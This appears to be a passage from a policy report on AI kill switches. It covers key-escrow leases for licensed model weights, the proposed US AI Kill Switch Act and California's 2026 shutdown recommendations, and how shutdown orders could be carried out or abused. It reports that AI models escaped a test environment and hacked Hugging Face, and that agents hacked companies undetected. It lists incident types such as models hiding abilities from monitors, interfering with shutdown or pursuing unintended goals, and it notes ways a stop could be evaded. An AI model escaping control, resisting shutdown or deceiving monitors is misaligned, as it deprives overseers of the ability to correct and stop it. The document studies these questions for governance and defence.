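Key escrow needs precise release conditions, such as the owner entering bankruptcy, ending support or failing to answer the custodian for 30 days. If the custodian then gives the bank readable weights, the owner permanently loses control of that copy. If it only renews the lease for the approved program, the weights stay inside the TEE and the owner loses little except the power to stop the bank from using the model. The model would still become less secure over time, because nobody would be repairing the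 program after the owner had gone.

A guaranteed minimum term has to include a compute budget and a price. Otherwise the owner could honour a one-year term but refuse to issue more tokens after the first 3 billion, or charge ten times as much for them. The term should also give the customer the right to keep using the current version unless the owner can show that it is dangerous. If the owner adopted a new ownership rule like Anthropic's, this would be the most important protection.

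A public revocation log would list each shutdown with its date and stated reason, and nobody could edit the entries later. Website security already uses public logs to expose certificates that an authority should not have issued. The log would have to include refused renewals as well as explicit revocations. A bank may not want criminals to know that its fraud checks are down, so the log could identify licensees by code and publish their entries after a delay. The log would help future customers judge a supplier, but it would not restore service to customers who had already lost it.

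Some customers want the right to change a model themselves. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Department of Defense seeks rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without their contractors' help. Such rights would address the worry about being stuck with an outdated model. They would also let the customer remove the model's safeguards, so an owner licensing a dangerous model should refuse to grant them.

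A fallback model from another developer is the only protection that does not depend on the owner, the custodian or a court. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, though it is mainly concerned with laws that would force developers to cut off access. The bank already runs a small open-weight model for its overnight summaries. It could also send that model a sample of each day's fraud cases and compare its answers with the licensed model's. If the smaller model missed too many frauds, the bank would find out before having to depend on it, and could add human reviewers to the plan.

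## Shutdown ordered by governments

In the arrangements described so far, the developer decides when to stop the bank's model, within the limits of their contract. A law can change this by requiring the developer to build a way to stop the model and to use it when a designated official orders a shutdown. The lease and the key broker would work as before, but the bank could no longer protect itself by negotiating with the developer, because a contract cannot override a valid government order.

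Governments can already interrupt a service indirectly, as when European sanctions led Microsoft to suspend Nayara's email. In 2026, lawmakers in Washington and officials in California proposed powers specifically for AI models.

### The American proposals

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. That same week, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source developers.

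Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order directed a state agency to report within two months on whether the law could require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it worked. The resulting recommendations appeared in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

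Two years before his September order, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included a shutdown duty. The order revived parts of the bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's 2026 recommendations | SB 1047 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that offer a model developed with over $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Developers of large AI systems | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train |
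| What they must build | The ability to stop answers, cut off one user or all of them, and shut the model down | A shutdown plan that outsiders have verified | The ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training starts |
| Who may order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The state | No official directly, though a court could |
| On what finding | A "covered incident" has occurred | An emergency | A breach of the law |
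| Review | By the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Not described in the announcement | Ordinary court proceedings |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not enacted | No bill yet | Vetoed |

The California Legislature used the phrase "promptly enact a full shutdown" in its summary of SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted more evidence behind the rules. In his 2026 order, he cited such evidence, including AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

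According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the House bill was still in committee on 15 September. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that Democrats will then control the Senate. In California, legislators can propose new bills from 7 December. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes governor-elect Xavier Becerra as promising to put "real shutdown authority into law".

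*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean among the proposals that would require a kill switch. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes an outline, released by three House members on 19 November, of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would allow officials to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The article criticizes both this phrase and California's "emergency" for not specifying what evidence would be enough.

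The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) suggests this was partly because a British switch would not stop systems built in the United States. That is true of a model running in an American data centre, but Britain could still order a custodian or data centre on its own territory to stop a local copy.

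### What the Secretary would have to find

The House bill lists four kinds of covered incident. Those that happen during structured testing do not count.

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
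- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower in one way, because the Secretary must find that an incident has already happened. It is also much broader, because only the second kind of incident it covers involves any harm.

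The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, so the company could argue that the exclusion for testing applied. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could reply that the break-in at Hugging Face happened outside the test. The models might also fall below the revenue threshold. Read strictly, it requires the model in question to have earned $500 million in the previous year, and a model still in testing may have earned nothing. DHS could fix this, since the bill lets it revise the definitions every year.

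Before ordering a stop, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it might only slow the model down or suspend one account. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for failing to build the switch.

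### Copies on a licensee's machines

The House bill does not distinguish between a model on its developer's servers and a copy on a customer's. The bank would have no duties, because it does not offer the model to anyone else. But a developer that also ran a large hosted service would have to be able to "stop inference" of the model, and DHS could decide that this included the bank's copy. If it did, a lease would be one of the few ways to comply, and a developer that had delivered readable weights would be unable to.

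The Department of Defense dropped Anthropic partly because it feared a kill switch, but under the bill another federal department might require the company to have one, unless the rules exempted military copies.

SB 1047 avoided this problem by defining a full shutdown to cover only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The duty would not have covered a readable copy on a customer's server. A leased copy is harder to classify, because the bank operates it but the developer can end its permission to run.

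The bill also does not mention custodians. DHS would send its order to the developer, who would have to pass it on. An escrow agent hired to protect the bank from the developer might hesitate, or keep renewing the lease because the contract says to do so during a dispute. The contract should specify whose orders the custodian must follow and require the developer to give the custodian the signed order instead of a summary.

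Even an obedient custodian might have to wait for the lease to run out. If the bank had a new 90-day lease and blocked the stop message, the model could run for another 90 days. If DHS treated each day as a separate violation, the developer could face a penalty of up to

90 × $20 million = $1.8 billion.

DHS might accept that the developer had done all it could, but few developers would want to rely on this. The bill would therefore probably encourage shorter leases, which would leave licensees more exposed to ordinary network failures.

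### Open weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can shut down its own hosted version, but it cannot stop the copies other people have downloaded, because no custodian holds a key to them.

A company that only publishes weights may fall outside the House bill, because it does not run the model as a service for others. A company that publishes weights and also sells a hosted version could be covered and unable to comply. The bill tells DHS to consider how a developer makes its weights available when revising the definitions. It leaves DHS free to exempt open models, or to write rules so strict that large developers stop releasing them.

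The sponsors seem to have been thinking mainly of hosted models. Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Newsom's order doesn't mention open weights or copies of models on customers' machines.

To stop an open model, a government would have to go to whoever was running it, or to the companies supplying the servers, network connection and power.

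### Other places to stop a system

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe kill switches at several "intervention levels", from the chips and buildings that a model needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner" that can carry out the stop, often an organisation other than the developer. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

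Applied to the bank, the levels look like this:

| Action | Who can carry it out | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one analyst's account | The bank | Only that analyst's work |
| Refuse to renew the lease | The custodian, or the developer through it | All the bank's work with that model |
| Block the server's network connection | The bank or its internet provider | Other services on that connection and, later, the lease |
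| Disconnect the GPUs | The bank | Every model on those GPUs |
| Cut the power to the building | The bank or its electricity supplier | Everything in the building |

Refusing to renew a model's lease affects less than cutting the power, but it still stops a bank's fraud checks along with whatever has gone wrong. If one employee is selling access, the bank can solve the problem by disabling that employee's account.

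Key revocation is most useful when the fault is in the model. The custodian could refuse renewals to every licensee, and all their copies would stop within one lease period. Revocation would also stop an AI agent (a system in which a model takes actions by itself) that used the bank's copy to attack another company. However, any password-stealing program the agent had already planted elsewhere would keep running, because it would not need the model.

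Revocation would not stop an agent that had switched to a different model, or someone running stolen, unencrypted weights. It also would not have helped in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was testing its own models and there was no customer's key to withhold.

Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the people responsible for them. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that cutting off a system locally is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that doing so worldwide would be almost impossible. He thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far.

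Before ordering a stop, an official has to know where the incident is coming from, which action would end it with the least disruption, and who can take that action. Under the bank's licence the developer cannot see the prompts, so it might not be able to tell the official even where the incident is coming from. The official would then need the bank's help, or would have to stop every licensee's copy as a precaution.

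Someone also has to confirm that the switch works. This is fairly easy with a lease, because the custodian can refuse to renew the lease on a spare server while an inspector checks that the server stops. The inspector should not depend on the developer for future work. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The state's recommendations include having officials assign the evaluations instead.

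### The case for a public power

Supporters argue that a developer may not stop its own model in time. Vermeer points out that a shutdown costs a company money and may help its competitors, so it has reasons to wait even when the switch is simple. A developer might also worry that customers would sue if it shut down a model over a false alarm, and a government order would give it a defence. California's power would apply only when a company refused to contain a system itself. Lieu, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" before it needs them.

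The House bill would speed up shutdowns less than this argument suggests. A developer would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. If DHS ordered a stop the moment the report arrived, and the bank had a 24-hour lease, the model could run for 16 days and process 560 million tokens. California's recommendations would cut the reporting period to 48 hours, which would reduce these figures to three days and 105 million tokens. Both periods start only when the developer learns of the incident, which may take weeks if it happens at the bank's site.

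### Fears of abuse

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the decision-maker, but the president can dismiss at will both the Secretary and the two officials the Secretary must consult. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, writes that "the catch" is that the Trump administration would make the decision.

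The worry about political misuse is plausible. In a case about another security power, a federal judge had found by August that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The House bill's broad definitions would make a pretext easier to find. The bill lists behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context" as an example of a model losing control. An official hostile to Anthropic could try to present Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a covered incident, although a court might well reject the argument.

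An order can also distort competition. If DHS stopped one developer's model for a month, some customers would move to a rival and might not come back. Developers would therefore have a reason to report each other's incidents and press for severe action. This objection is weaker than the political one, because competitors already complain to regulators in other industries, and those regulators can check the evidence.

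Foreign customers face a greater risk. If the bank is in Brazil and the developer is in California, an American order to the developer would end the bank's lease even if nothing had gone wrong in Brazil and no Brazilian law required a stop. A state order could have a similar effect, since 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, according to Newsom's order. Under the House bill, only the developer could ask for reconsideration or go to court, and the bank would get a notice "to the extent practicable".

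The bank could ask for a quorum of custodians with a majority outside the United States. That might protect the bank from an American order, but the developer could not then guarantee a shutdown and might be breaking American law. A fallback model would be more dependable if it had open weights or came from a developer in another country.

### Limits on the power to order a stop

| Safeguard | What it would help prevent | Cost in an emergency | Under the House bill |
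|---|---|---|---|
| Court approval | Orders with little evidence behind them | Delay, unless approval can come afterwards | Court review only if the developer asks for it |
| Several signatories | One official acting alone | Deadlock, or a signatory nobody can reach | Two other officials give advice but cannot block the order |
| Time limit | A temporary stop becoming permanent | The model may restart before anyone has fixed it | None |
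| Published record | Secret or selective use | Little, if publication can wait | A report to Congress, with no deadline |

A government shutdown order could take effect before a court approves it. In some emergencies, American officials can start a wiretap without a court order if they apply for one within 48 hours. Under a similar rule for shutdowns, the custodian would stop renewals immediately and resume them if no judge had approved the order within two days.

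An appeal is much less useful to a bank if it comes after the shutdown. The appeals court that would hear cases under the House bill took more than six months to rule on Anthropic's challenge to its supply-chain designation. The court could suspend a shutdown order while it considered the case, but the bill does not require it to.

Requiring several signatures is harder than it looks if the signatories hold shares of the key. Because any n − t + 1 custodians can block a renewal, making a stop require four out of five means setting t to 2, so any two custodians can release the key. With the same 5% chance of compromise for each custodian as before, the chance of a wrongful release is

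1 − (0.95)⁵ − 5(0.05)(0.95)⁴ ≈ 2.3%,

compared with 0.12% when three must agree. It would be better to give officials no shares at all. The custodians could keep their 3-of-5 scheme and obey a shutdown order only if, for example, a judge and the responsible agency had both signed it.

A time limit on shutdown orders suits leased models especially well, because the custodian can reverse the stop by renewing the lease. An order might last seven days. If the danger had not passed, the official could extend the order before it expired, but would need fresh evidence for each extension.

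Publication is the easiest of these safeguards. The House bill would exempt companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information requests, which is reasonable for details of an unrepaired flaw. DHS could still publish, after a delay if necessary, the developer's name, the kind of incident, and the dates each order was issued and lifted. It should also publish the incidents on which it decided not to act. With both lists, a court or a journalist could check whether an administration was shutting down its critics' models but not its friends'.
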